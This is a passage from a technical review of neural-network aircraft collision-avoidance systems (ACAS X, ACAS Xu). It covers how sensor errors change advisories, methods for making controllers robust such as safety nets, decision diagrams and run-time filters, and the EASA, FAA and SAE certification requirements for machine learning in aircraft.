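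The ACAS X simulator included sensor, aircraft and pilot models, but the 2020 description doesn't specify whether the sensor model added noise. The failures the search found could therefore come entirely from the aircraft's movements or the pilots' responses. To attribute a failure to sensor noise, an analyst would have to replay the encounter with exact sensor readings and leave every other random event unchanged. The search finds likely paths to an NMAC but doesn't estimate the total probability of all such paths, so it can't replace a Monte Carlo estimate of the NMAC rate.

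### Encounters where a small error can decide the outcome

Simulations with and without sensor errors support the first three entries in this table. The evidence for the others is partial or comes only from how the system chooses its advisories.

| Encounter | What a small error can change | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal altitudes | Which aircraft climbs and which descends | Simulated examples |
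| Edge of the alerting region | Whether an advisory comes, and when | Simulated examples |
| Late reversal | Whether the system reverses its advice in time | Simulated example |
| Near-symmetric head-on | The direction of a turn, or whether an alert comes | Partly simulated, partly inferred |
| Slow closure | The estimated time to closest approach | Inferred |
| Several intruders | Which intruder has most influence on the advisory | Inferred |

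When two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, altimeter errors can make the higher one appear to be the lower. Stroeve's *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* gives a TCAS II example in which the second aircraft is 84 ft above the first. Without errors, the upper aircraft climbs, the lower one descends, and they pass 684 ft apart. In one run with errors, the upper aircraft is told to descend and the lower one to climb, and the separation is 516 ft. The aircraft move about 600 ft relative to each other in both cases, but in the second, the first 84 ft of that movement only brings them level. With a combined altimeter error of 76 ft, their order would appear reversed about 13% of the time. Crossing in altitude is more dangerous if one pilot responds late or not at all.

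At the edge of the alerting region, an error can delay an advisory or remove it. In another of Stroeve's examples, one aircraft descends towards another that is flying level. Both receive advisories and pass 1,192 ft apart when there are no errors. Errors sometimes leave the level aircraft without an advisory, and in one such run the two still passed safely, 980 ft apart, because the descending aircraft levelled off. A delay matters more when time is short. At a climb rate of 1,500 ft per minute, a 2.6-second delay reduces separation by 65 ft, almost two-thirds of the vertical limit for an NMAC. Noise near this edge could also cause split advisories by making the system alternate between an alert and "clear of conflict", but the 2018 study doesn't measure how many of its split advisories came from noise.

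A late reversal leaves little time to correct another mistake. Stroeve simulated two descending aircraft with ACAS Xa, where only the first aircraft's pilot follows advisories. The first advisory is to keep descending. Without sensor errors, ACAS Xa reverses it to a climb five seconds later, and the aircraft pass 1,376 ft apart. In one run with sensor errors, it instead issues an advisory to descend faster, and the result is a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

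Reversals can also lead to an NMAC when the sensors are perfect. In a different encounter, one pilot responded slowly and had only just begun to level off when ACAS Xa reversed the advisory to a descent. The other aircraft had already reversed to a climb, and the encounter ended in an NMAC. In the same encounter with no response from the slow pilot, the aircraft passed 450 ft apart. A sensor error that delays an advisory by a few seconds could plausibly have the same effect as a slow pilot, although this example doesn't test that.

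In a near-symmetric head-on encounter, left and right turns have almost equal scores, so a small bearing error can determine which one the system advises. The danger, as in the earlier head-on examples, is that the system repeatedly switches between them. The four simulation studies don't measure how often random noise overcomes the penalty for reversals. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos found more NMACs with noisy sensors in their artificial encounters, many of them head-on, but they attributed the weakness to missed alerts.

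When two aircraft are closing slowly, a small speed error causes a large error in the estimated time to closest approach. Suppose an intruder is 3,000 ft away and closing at 50 ft per second, so the estimated time is 60 seconds. An error of 25 ft per second changes the estimate to 40 or 120 seconds. If the aircraft were 78,000 ft apart and closing at 1,300 ft per second, the same error would change the 60-second estimate by only about one second.

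Even so, none of the collision paths in the worst-case search began with a tail chase, where the aircraft also close slowly. Stroeve's 2023 encounters don't show how much random noise matters in tail chases, because the two aircraft's courses always differ by at least 15 degrees at the reference time.

Stroeve's later simulations of ACAS Xu show another problem that can occur when aircraft fly at similar speeds. Two drones fly at 110 knots on courses that converge at 45 degrees, and the pilot of one follows the system's guidance for staying well clear. That drone repeatedly turns away and back without getting past the other, a condition called livelock. This happens even without sensor errors, and it disappears when the manoeuvring drone flies faster. With sensor errors and variable pilot delays, some runs still end in livelock, while in another the drone passes 1.8 km behind the other aircraft.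 These are individual examples and none is an NMAC, so they can't be used to estimate how often noise would cause one with ACAS Xu.

With several intruders, the best advisory can score only slightly higher than the next best, even when the best response to each intruder alone is clear. The early ACAS Xu logic can combine each advisory's scores across intruders by adding them or by using the worst one. This invented example uses higher scores for better advisories.

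| | Left turn | Right turn |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder A | −10 | −2 |
| Intruder B | −3 | −9 |
| Sum | −13 | −11 |
| Worst score | −10 | −9 |

The system advises a right turn for intruder A alone, with a margin of 8, and a left turn for intruder B alone, with a margin of 6. For both together it advises a right turn, but the margin is only 2 if it adds each turn's scores for the two intruders, and 1 if it uses each turn's worst score. If a sensor error lowers the right-turn score for intruder B from −9 to −12, the advisory changes to a left turn under both rules.

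The studies by Stroeve, his colleagues, and Wu and Lee all simulate pairs of aircraft, so they don't test this effect. In one simulation by Julian and colleagues, ten aircraft all follow the networks' advice for 80 seconds. No two come closer than 5,564 ft, although a few reverse their turns as different intruders become more urgent.

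## Designing controllers that tolerate sensor error

Engineers can correct a network's mistakes in copying its lookup table, or they can design the controller to tolerate errors in its inputs. A more accurate copy doesn't help when the tracker puts the intruder on the wrong side, because the table itself would advise the wrong turn. Designing for input errors can help, but it usually makes the controller more cautious and can lead to more alerts.

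### Safety nets

A safety net is a table of the inputs for which a network gives the wrong advisory. The controller checks this table first and runs the network only if the input isn't there.

In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), released open-source safety nets for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. They build each one in three steps:

1. Train the network on every point of its lookup table.
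2. Run the trained network at all of those points and compare its advisories with the table's.
3. Store every point where the two differ, together with the table's advisory.

If the table advises left at a bearing of 18 degrees but the network advises right, the safety net stores that grid point. In flight, the program rounds the estimated state to the nearest grid point. A measured bearing of 20 degrees rounds to 18, so the controller returns left without running the network.

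A less accurate network only makes the safety net larger, so Christensen and colleagues looked for the design with the smallest combined size of network and safety net. They tried 2 to 7 hidden layers, 25 to 200 units per layer and three types of unit, and trained each combination five times. Three to five layers of 50 to 100 ReLU units generally worked best, with training that rewarded only choosing the right advisory and ignored the scores.

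| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Average time per decision, desktop processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4 GiB that an ACAS X table needs, and report that the safety nets are about 860 and 18 times smaller. But the HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS tables are themselves much smaller than the ACAS X table. Storing each grid point's advisory in one byte would take about 2 MiB for HorizontalCAS and 35 MiB for VerticalCAS, in each case less than the corresponding safety net. More compact storage could shrink the VerticalCAS safety net to an estimated 20 MiB. The study is therefore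 better evidence that the method works than that it saves space. A safety net for the full ACAS X would be considerably larger.

These networks also don't reproduce the table's scores, so the controller can't average scores over several possible states or apply online costs.

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) presents an earlier version that covers whole regions of inputs. As Christensen and colleagues describe it, the method divides the inputs into boxes along the table's grid lines. A verification tool checks whether the network's possible advisories in each box are consistent with the table's, and the safety net stores every box where consistency isn't proven. The test covered 304,000 boxes, all with zero time to loss of vertical separation and the same pair of aircraft speeds. The networks matched the table in about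 95% of cases, and the stored corrections took only 39 to 162 kB.

The DLR guarantee applies only at grid points, so it depends on the rounding step. With grid points at bearings of 0 and 9 degrees, for example, a bearing of 4.4 degrees rounds to 0 and a bearing of 4.6 degrees rounds to 9. If the table gives different advisories at those points, an error of 0.2 degrees can change the advisory. The box method avoids the rounding, but a small error can still move an input into a neighbouring box with a different advisory.

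Neither version makes the table's advice less sensitive to noise. In the earlier example with two turns, the table switches from right to left at a bearing of zero, but the network switches at 2 degrees. With an intruder at 3 degrees and a tracker error with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the network advises the wrong turn about 31% of the time. A safety net on a fine enough grid would reduce this to 7%, the same as the table, with the remaining errors coming from the sensor.

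### Compressing the table without a network

Boniol and colleagues compress the ACAS Xu table itself using binary decision diagrams. A binary decision diagram is a chart of yes-or-no questions about an input written in binary digits. The program keeps only one copy of identical parts of the chart and drops any question whose answer makes no difference.

How the program numbers the grid affects how much it can merge. In this invented example, the system turns only if the intruder is near the centre line:

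| Intruder's position | Far left | Near left | Near right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Clear of conflict | Turn | Turn | Clear of conflict |
| Ordinary binary | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
| Gray code | 00 | 01 | 11 | 10 |

Boniol and colleagues use Gray code, in which neighbouring values differ by only one digit, because the program can then choose the advisory from the second digit alone. With ordinary binary numbers, it would need both digits.

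Each state in the five tables is identified by thirty binary digits. The program searches for a good order in which to test these digits in the decision diagram. For the table used after a strong right turn, reordering cut the diagram from 902,180 to 483,638 nodes.

The finished diagrams take up 1.8 to 2.8 MB each, compared with 944 MB for each original table. Part of that reduction comes from leaving out the scores. A list of the advisories alone, at one byte for each of the roughly 90 million states, would take up about 90 MB, which is 32 to 50 times the size of a diagram.

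On a desktop computer, a decision took an average of 0.45 microseconds with the diagram, 1.6 with a network and 123 with the original table. On a small BeagleBone Green board, the diagram averaged 7 microseconds and a network 514. All of these times are short enough, since the system decides only once per second. The diagram's advantage is that it runs on cheap hardware and returns exactly the advisory in the table.

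The diagrams don't store scores, so they can handle only one intruder and can't support averaging over possible states. ACAS Xu compares scores to choose an advisory when there are several intruders. Boniol and colleagues estimate that adding the lowest score would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger.

An exact diagram makes the table easier to check. Boniol and colleagues proved, for example, that the table always returns "clear of conflict" for a slower intruder directly behind the ownship, flying in nearly the same direction and at least 8,500 ft away. A similar search should be able to list every grid state where an error of one grid step changes the advisory, but they don't report one.

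### Repairing a network with counterexamples

Engineers can also use a verification tool's counterexamples as training data. For the earlier network that wrongly advises right between 20 and 22 degrees, the tool might return 21 degrees. The engineer adds that bearing to the training data with the correct advisory, left, and retrains the network. The faulty region might only shrink to between 20 and 20.6 degrees, in which case the tool finds another counterexample and the engineer repeats the process. Retraining can also create errors elsewhere, so the engineer has to check the whole network after each round.

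*Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (2021) presents a method that adjusts a trained network directly. Its ACAS Xu example aims to make the network return "weak left", as the table does, in a region where it had returned something else. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) describes another method, ART, which penalizes a network during training for breaking a stated safety rule. The paper also proposes an extra layer that changes the network's output whenever the output breaks a rule. With this layer, all 45 early-prototype networks satisfy the rules that apply to them.

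These methods are limited by the rules and advisories they enforce. The ACAS Xu table breaks four of the ten usual rules, so enforcing those four can make a network match the table less closely. The extra layer also relies on the received input, so if a sensor error makes a nearby intruder appear outside the range where a rule applies, the layer won't enforce that rule.

Engineers can train a network to tolerate sensor noise by adding slightly altered inputs to the training data, each labeled with the original advisory. This works well far from the boundaries between advisories, but near a boundary it can teach the network the wrong advisory.

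### Reducing the perception errors that matter most

In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) trained a camera-based detector to miss fewer aircraft when a miss is most likely to cause a collision. Standard training counts every miss equally, even when the aircraft are too close for any manoeuvre to help.

They first calculated the risk of missing or detecting an intruder in each state, assuming that later misses happen about as often as with an ordinary detector. The weight of a state is the difference:

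w(s) = risk if missed − risk if detected

These invented figures show how the weight changes as the aircraft approach each other:

| Time to loss of horizontal separation | Risk if missed | Risk if detected | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 15 seconds | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 3 seconds | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

At 35 seconds the detector will have more chances to detect the intruder, and at 3 seconds it is too late to avoid it. The training program samples states in proportion to their weight, so it would use 25 times as many images from the middle row as from either of the other rows.

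Corso and colleagues also added the risk to the training loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ [p · risk if detected + (1 − p) · risk if missed]

Here p is the detector's confidence that an aircraft is present, and λ sets how much the risk counts. Raising p by 0.1 lowers the term in brackets by 0.05 in the middle row but by only 0.002 in the other two rows.

The detectors were tested in 1,000 simulated encounters that would all have ended in a near mid-air collision (NMAC) without a manoeuvre. The study defined an NMAC as a separation of less than 100 m horizontally and 50 m vertically. The new sampling method alone reduced NMACs by 33%, and adding the new loss brought the reduction to 37%. The new loss alone had only a slight effect.

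On a separate set of test images, the detector found only slightly more aircraft (39%, up from 38%) and gave no more false detections than before. Most of the benefit therefore came from finding aircraft at the right time.

The simulated aircraft flew straight and approached from roughly ahead. Once the camera detected an intruder, the simulation gave the controller the intruder's exact altitude and vertical rate, so the results cover missed detections but not position errors. The method also assumes that each estimate depends only on the current state. A tracker breaks that assumption because it uses information from earlier images, which could make a single missed detection less serious.

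### Training a controller on false positions

In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*, Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026) trained the controller itself to cope with errors. They simulated delivery drones that follow fixed routes and avoid each other only by changing speed. Each drone relies on satellite positions for itself and the traffic around it. In this study, an NMAC means two drones come within 100 m of each other horizontally.

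The controller learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward that penalises getting too close to other drones. A second network, called the critic, estimates the future reward from each state. After ordinary training, the program continues with some false inputs. With probability R, it replaces the true input at a given step with:

false input = true input − κ · sign(∇V)

Here κ is the largest error allowed in each input, such as 60 m in each position coordinate, and ∇V is the rate at which the critic's estimate changes with that input. If the estimate rises by 0.002 for every extra metre between two drones along one axis, the formula places the other drone 60 m closer, which lowers the estimate by 0.12. The calculation is quick because it uses only the slope of the estimate and doesn't search through all possible errors.

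The reward still depends on the drones' true positions. One further penalty encourages the controller to act similarly on true and false inputs, and a second encourages it to stay close to its original behaviour when the inputs are accurate. With only the first penalty, NMACs were common even when the inputs were accurate. With only the second, performance fell sharply once more than about half the inputs were false.

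The ordinary controller had almost no near mid-air collisions (NMACs) until about 25% of inputs were false, while the retrained controller had almost none up to 35%. When 95% of inputs were false, the ordinary controller had about 18 NMACs per simulation run and the retrained controller had about 5.

Zongo and colleagues also derive a limit on the average loss of future reward:

average loss ≤ γR/(1 − γ) · Q · √(2B)

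Q is the largest possible size of the future reward, B measures how much the controller's choices differ between true and false inputs, and γ sets how much later rewards count. In the experiments γ is 0.99, so the first factor is about 35 when R is 0.35. The loss can never exceed 2Q, so for that R the formula gives a tighter limit only if B is below about 0.0017. The paper doesn't report B, so the simulations are stronger evidence than the formula.

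The training errors may also differ from the most dangerous ones. The formula produces errors that lower the critic's estimate, so they will usually make traffic look closer than it is. An error that makes a nearby drone look farther away would raise the estimate, and the training doesn't directly target errors of that kind.

Another limitation is that the program decides independently at each step whether to use a false input. A real attacker can shift a position gradually and keep the track believable. Zongo and colleagues expect their controller to have a smaller advantage against such attacks. They also compared it only with a controller that had no noise training, so the results don't show whether their method is better than training with random noise.

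### Acting on the worst case

A controller can also allow for errors during flight, without retraining. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) tests this with a similar drone controller trained only on accurate positions. A filter assumes a maximum error and gives the controller the most dangerous positions and speeds consistent with the measurements.

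Suppose two drones appear 170 m apart along one axis, and each position could be wrong by 42 m. The filter moves each drone 42 m towards the other, so the controller receives a separation of 86 m. It then responds as if the drones were that close, usually by slowing down.

The simulated errors made traffic look farther away and less likely to converge. The table gives results from 100 runs at each error level. The filter assumed a maximum position error of 42 m in every run.

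| Largest error in each position coordinate | NMACs without the filter | NMACs with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 2 | 8 |
| 15 m | 19 | 2 |
| 30 m | 31 | 1 |
| 45 m | 23 | 1 |
| 60 m | 67 | 8 |

Averaged over all error levels, the filter cut NMACs by about 90%, but it needs a realistic error limit. When Zongo and Wei assumed a maximum error of only 6 m, NMACs stayed high once the true errors reached 15 m. They also assumed headings are always accurate, and note that false headings could make the filter fail by making a head-on encounter look like a crossing one.

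Zongo and Wei also tried a second filter, which overrides the controller's actions. It calculates a safety measure from distance and closing speed for the same worst-case positions, and rejects any speed change that would lower the measure by more than 20% in the next second. The filter had no measurable benefit at most settings. Zongo and Wei think it interrupts the longer sequences of speed changes that the controller has learned, because it looks only one second ahead. They think it could still help with certification, because an explicit limit on actions is easier to prove than the behaviour of a learned controller.

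A related method, CARRL, finds the worst case separately for each action:

a* = argmax over a of min Q(s′, a), for all s′ within ε of the measured state

In this invented example, the measured miss distance is 700 ft and could be wrong by 300 ft either way.

| Advisory | Score at 400 ft | Score at 700 ft | Score at 1,000 ft | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | −60 | 0 | 0 | −60 |
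| Weak left | −5 | −2 | −2 | −5 |

A controller that treats the measurement as exact chooses "clear of conflict", while CARRL chooses a weak left turn. Unlike score averaging, CARRL's rule does not account for how likely each state is, so even a remote chance of a collision can trigger an alert.

The rule helps less with the choice between two opposite turns. In the earlier example, a bearing error of up to 5 degrees lowers each turn's worst score by 0.05, so CARRL still chooses the same turn.

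*Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021) suggests setting the error limit ε to two standard deviations of the sensor error, which covers about 95% of normally distributed errors. With three independent inputs, the chance that all three errors are within their limits is about 87%. For the modelled TCAS antenna, the limit would be 20 degrees of bearing, or about 3,600 ft to either side at a range of 10,000 ft. Almost any nearby traffic could then appear to be on a collision course.

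The published tests of CARRL used simulated robots and pedestrians, not aircraft. In one example from *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an ordinary controller collided with a moving obstacle when its inputs contained errors, but CARRL avoided the obstacle. CARRL took about 20 milliseconds per decision. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also reports better performance under input errors, but notes that the calculated worst case can be worse than the true one.

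### Switching to a fallback

A run-time monitor checks for signs that the inputs are unreliable and switches to a simpler response if it finds them. One type uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. For example, normal images might have a reconstruction error of about 1, and the alarm threshold might be 3. If sun glare produced an image with an error of 6, the monitor would stop using the camera's estimate and switch to the simpler response.

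*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) tested such a monitor on a simulated aircraft that had to stay within 6 m of a runway's centre line. When the monitor intervened, the aircraft braked to a stop. In more than 80% of those runs, the aircraft would otherwise have failed. False alarms were rare.

The method is harder to use in collision avoidance because an aircraft in flight can't stop. It could fall back on another sensor or a rule-based system, but that works only if the replacement doesn't depend on the same faulty data. A monitor that looks for unusual inputs may also miss a constant bearing error, since each reading can look normal.

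### The cost of caution

Caution can cause collisions as well as prevent them. When Zongo and Wei added their filter in the drone test with accurate positions, NMACs rose from 2 to 8 in 100 runs. Such small counts could partly reflect chance, but Zongo and Wei saw a similar problem when they assumed even larger errors. The filter also makes drones slow down more often, which could lengthen flights and reduce how many the airspace can handle, but they didn't measure either effect.

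With a pilot on board, extra alerts are the more obvious drawback. *Adaptive Stress Testing* describes a test of ACAS X that counts alerts when two aircraft fly level exactly 500 ft apart vertically. Suppose a system requires 400 ft of separation and allows for two standard deviations of altimeter error. With the combined standard deviation of 76 ft from the previous section, it would treat a measured 500 ft as 348 ft and issue an alert.

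Pilots who get many unnecessary alerts may come to distrust the system and ignore a necessary one. None of these studies measures that effect, but Stroeve's simulations suggest how much it could matter. In encounters with turns and changes in vertical rate, sensor errors added 147 NMACs per 100,000 encounters for ACAS Xa. A more cautious design that prevented all of them would lose that benefit if it also raised each pilot's chance of ignoring every advisory from 10% to about 10.6%.

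## What aviation certification asks for

Regulators have approved collision avoidance logic stored in a table, but a trained network would be new to them. In October 2026 the joint industry standard for machine learning in aircraft was still a draft. European regulators had published guidance and begun turning it into rules, while the FAA had set out principles and plans.

### How conventional software gains approval

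A collision avoidance system begins with a performance standard, which RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe usually write together. For ACAS X, the standard includes the decision logic, as computer code and tables. The FAA then issues an order telling manufacturers how to build equipment to the standard, and each manufacturer must show that its equipment complies. According to Katz and colleagues, the designers of ACAS X spent 15 months alternating between simulations and changes to the logic. A manufacturer doesn't repeat that work, because it mainly has to show that its unit follows the published logic. If it replaced the tables with a neural network, it would also have to show that the network's advice is acceptable.

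The usual standard for airborne software is DO-178C. Engineers write requirements, develop a design from them and then write the code. They must be able to trace each piece of code to a requirement and each requirement to a test. The amount of evidence they must provide depends on the software's assurance level, which reflects the worst effect a failure could have.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise in the code |
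|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every condition, showing that each can change a decision by itself |
| B | Hazardous | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No set coverage of the code |
| E | None | Outside the standard |

A reviewer can find the line of TCAS II code that applies the 900 ft cut-off for resolution advisories and test it just above and below that height. If a network had learned the same rule, the rule would be spread across thousands of weights rather than held in any single one. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, identifies this loss of traceability as a gap in the current approach.

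Code coverage doesn't help much either. The program that runs a network is a short loop of multiplications, additions and comparisons with zero. Running it on one encounter will usually execute every line and produce both outcomes of each comparison, which could satisfy even the level A criterion. But that run tests only one of the network's many patterns of on and off units.

### What EASA wants to know about a trained model

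The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper extends the usual development process with steps for preparing data, training a model and checking the result. It also distinguishes the trained model from the inference model, the version that runs on the aircraft. The distinction matters near an advisory boundary, where different rounding on the aircraft's processor could change which score is best.

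Christensen and colleagues list the relevant objectives and match them to the new numbers in Proposed Issue 03.

| Issue 02 | What the applicant should provide | Proposed Issue 03 |
|---|---|---|
| LM-04 | Measurable limits on how much worse the model performs on new data | S-LM-06 and SU-LM-14 |
| LM-10 | Tests of the trained model against its requirements | SU-LM-11 |
| LM-12 | Evidence of stability over the whole operating domain | SU-LM-12 |
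| LM-13 | Evidence of robustness in adverse conditions | SU-LM-13 |
| IMP-09 and IMP-10 | The same two kinds of evidence for the inference model | SU-IMP-07 |

A stable model gives similar outputs for similar inputs. EASA expects evidence of stability from normal cases, edge cases and points where the model behaves unusually. For robustness, it also expects tests on inputs unlike the training data. An advisory has to change at some boundary, so the applicant needs to define which changes are acceptable.

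The operating domain is the set of conditions in which the model is meant to work. Some researchers define it for ACAS Xu by the ranges of the network's inputs, such as distance and speed. Others include weather, time of day and the pilot's reaction time. Christensen and colleagues treat the two definitions as equivalent for their purposes, but the definitions differ for sensor errors. A false bearing usually lies within the permitted range, so it counts as a normal input under a definition based only on input ranges.

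The same problem limits their case for safety nets, the stored corrections that make a network match its table at every grid point. They argue that checking every grid point provides the evidence of stability and robustness that EASA wants. This is their own interpretation of the objectives, and it fits agreement with the table better than it fits robustness to sensor noise.

In the earlier example with two turns, an intruder might be 9 degrees to the right while the sensor places it 9 degrees to the left. The table and the corrected network both advise a right turn for the false bearing, so the check would count the decision as correct even though the aircraft turns towards the intruder. This 18-degree error is less than two standard deviations for the modelled TCAS antenna.

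EASA released Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026. The new version covers more techniques, including reinforcement learning, and adds "advanced automation", in which a human may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). That category could include an unmanned aircraft that follows ACAS Xu advisories automatically. Issue 03 keeps the objectives for stability and robustness but splits the generalisation objective into a limit set in advance and a check after training.

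Comments closed on 12 August. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) still called Issue 03 a proposal, and no final version appeared to be public by late October.

Issue 02 therefore remains the main reference, and EASA is also basing rules on it, as the agency explains in *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. EASA proposed a first set of general specifications in November 2025. It planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to each area of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

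### The FAA roadmap and the joint standard

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from July 2024, has no comparable list of objectives. In it, the agency acknowledges that industry lacks a method for assuring the safety of AI. The agency distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, which continue to change. The collision avoidance networks are learned systems. The FAA also wants developers to start with lower-risk uses and extend the methods as they gain experience, which makes collision avoidance an unlikely place to start.

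No second version of the roadmap appeared to be public by late 2026. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify machine learning for uses such as collision avoidance.

The joint standard, called ARP6983 by SAE International and ED-324 by EUROCAE, could eventually supply a method. Older papers call it AS6983, with SAE's prefix for a standard (AS) instead of a recommended practice (ARP). A first SAE ballot in April 2025 drew about 1,800 comments, and at the time the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December. The committee plans separate reports on use cases and reinforcement learning for June 2027.

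The first issue will cover only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and only models that do not change in service. A network trained to copy a table meets both conditions, but the drone controllers in the previous section do not, because they were trained by reinforcement learning.

The draft also allows machine learning only up to level C, and this second limit could exclude the collision avoidance networks. Christensen and colleagues warn that a wrong advisory could have catastrophic results, and if a safety assessment reached the same conclusion, it would indicate level A. A designer can sometimes justify a lower level for one component by adding an independent safeguard. But for sensor errors, a safeguard isn't independent if it receives the same false position as the network.

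### What the ACAS Xu standard requires of its inputs

RTCA publishes the ACAS Xu standard as DO-386, and EUROCAE publishes it as ED-275. Christensen and colleagues take these surveillance requirements from it:

- aircraft speeds from 0 to 600 knots;
- closing speeds of up to 1,200 knots head-on;
- a surveillance range of up to 14 nautical miles, or about 85,000 ft, for head-on traffic.

The early-prototype networks only cover aircraft up to 60,760 ft apart. At a closing speed of 1,200 knots, aircraft at that distance would meet in 30 seconds, compared with 42 seconds at 85,000 ft. In the version of HorizontalCAS that Christensen and colleagues used, both aircraft always fly at 200 ft per second, or about 118 knots. An applicant would therefore need evidence for far more encounters than either set of research networks covers.

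These ranges define which encounters the system has to handle. They don't limit the difference between a reported position and the true one, so an assurance argument also needs accuracy figures for each sensor, such as those in the radar standard, DO-366.

### An example assurance argument

An assurance argument links a safety claim to the evidence for it. According to Christensen and colleagues, Gabreau and colleagues set out a full assurance argument in 2022 for an ACAS Xu controller with a safety net. In the simpler example below, a manufacturer wants to use a network for horizontal advisories. The manufacturer's main claim is that the risk ratio stays below an agreed limit throughout the operating domain, provided sensor errors fit a stated model.

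The manufacturer first has to justify that error model with figures for random errors, slow drift, constant bias, delays and missing reports. Laboratory tests and equipment standards can supply many of these figures, and flights can check them against real conditions. The ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters in two major tests, partly to validate its simulations. A later nine-month evaluation on flights across the United States showed that the tracker needed further adjustment. A few test aircraft still can't represent every installation or fault.

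Narrowing the operating domain would make this step easier. Christensen and colleagues assume airspace in which every aircraft broadcasts its position by ADS-B, so the system would not depend on antenna bearings. The manufacturer would then have to exclude aircraft without ADS-B and explain what happens when jamming removes the signal.

The next thing to show is that the network agrees with the table, and the best evidence is an exhaustive check. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a full ACAS Xu grid would have about 1.2 billion states in each of its partitions. At their desktop speed of 20 microseconds per decision, checking one partition would take about 7 hours and checking 40 would take about 11 days. A larger network would take longer to check, but the check would still be practical. It would not show how the network behaves between grid points or whether the table's advice is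 right.

For local robustness, the manufacturer needs a rule that permits harmless changes of advisory. It could use the table's scores to limit how much worse an advisory may be:

max over b of Q(x, b) − Q(x, f(x + e)) ≤ η, for every error e up to δ

Here x is the true state, Q is the table's score (higher is better), and f(x + e) is the network's advisory when the input has error e. δ is the largest allowed error, and η is the largest acceptable loss of score. An error may therefore change the advisory to a turn that is almost as good, but not to one that is much worse.

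In the example with two turns, the gap between the scores changes by 0.02 per degree. If the error limit δ is 4 degrees, the worst case is an intruder almost 4 degrees to one side that appears on the other. The wrong turn then scores nearly 0.08 lower than the correct one, so η has to be at least 0.08. An error limit of 8 degrees would require an η of 0.16, and the manufacturer would have to justify that loss in score or use a better sensor.

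A verification tool can check the rule for one decision at a time. But the table's scores assume every later decision uses the exact state. If the same error continues, the next decision may also be wrong, and the true loss can exceed η.

The argument therefore also needs closed-loop evidence. A reachability proof can follow repeated decisions with an error at every step, but existing proofs cover far less than the ACAS Xu speed range. Julian and Kochenderfer's horizontal proof covers only one pair of speeds and assumes exact sensors. Bak and Tran found collisions with the early-prototype networks even with perfect sensors, which would defeat the claim for those networks over the full speed range.

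The risk ratio then has to come from simulation, since it may be impossible to prove that no error can cause an NMAC. The result depends on how realistically the simulation models encounters and pilot behaviour, as well as on the error model. The manufacturer would have to report how the result changes with these assumptions, especially the one about pilots, which mattered more than sensor noise in Stroeve's simulations.

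Finally, run-time monitoring can catch inputs that break the argument's assumptions. A range check detects a speed or distance outside the operating domain, and comparing two sensors can expose some false positions. Monitoring can also continue after approval. Katz and colleagues note that TCAS and ACAS X broadcast information about every resolution advisory, which analysts already collect to find problems. But there is no broadcast when the system fails to give an advisory it should have given.

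### Why persistent bias is the largest gap

Independent errors are easier to measure and easier to include in a simulation. Persistent bias affects each part of the argument differently.

| Evidence | Does it cover a persistent bias? |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the table | No, because it compares advisories for the same received input |
| Local robustness | Yes, for one decision, if δ includes the bias |
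| Closed-loop proof | Yes, if the allowed error includes the bias |
| Simulated risk ratio | Only if the simulation keeps the bias from one second to the next |
| Run-time monitoring | Only if an independent measurement can reveal it |

In a proof, the error limit must cover both the bias and the random error, and a larger limit makes the proof more likely to fail. Simulation can handle larger errors by weighting them by probability, but if it draws a new bearing error every second, it can miss cases where an intruder keeps appearing on the wrong side.

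Changing the simulation is simple, because the program only has to draw one bias per aircraft and keep it. Finding realistic values to draw from is harder. One hour of flight at one reading per second gives 3,600 samples of random error, but those readings may all share the same bias, in which case they provide only one sample for estimating how bias varies between aircraft.

To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 installations has a bearing bias above 3 degrees, the manufacturer would have to measure about 3,000 installations and find none above the limit, according to the 3/N rule for events that never occur in a sample. Flying more hours on the same aircraft wouldn't reduce that number.

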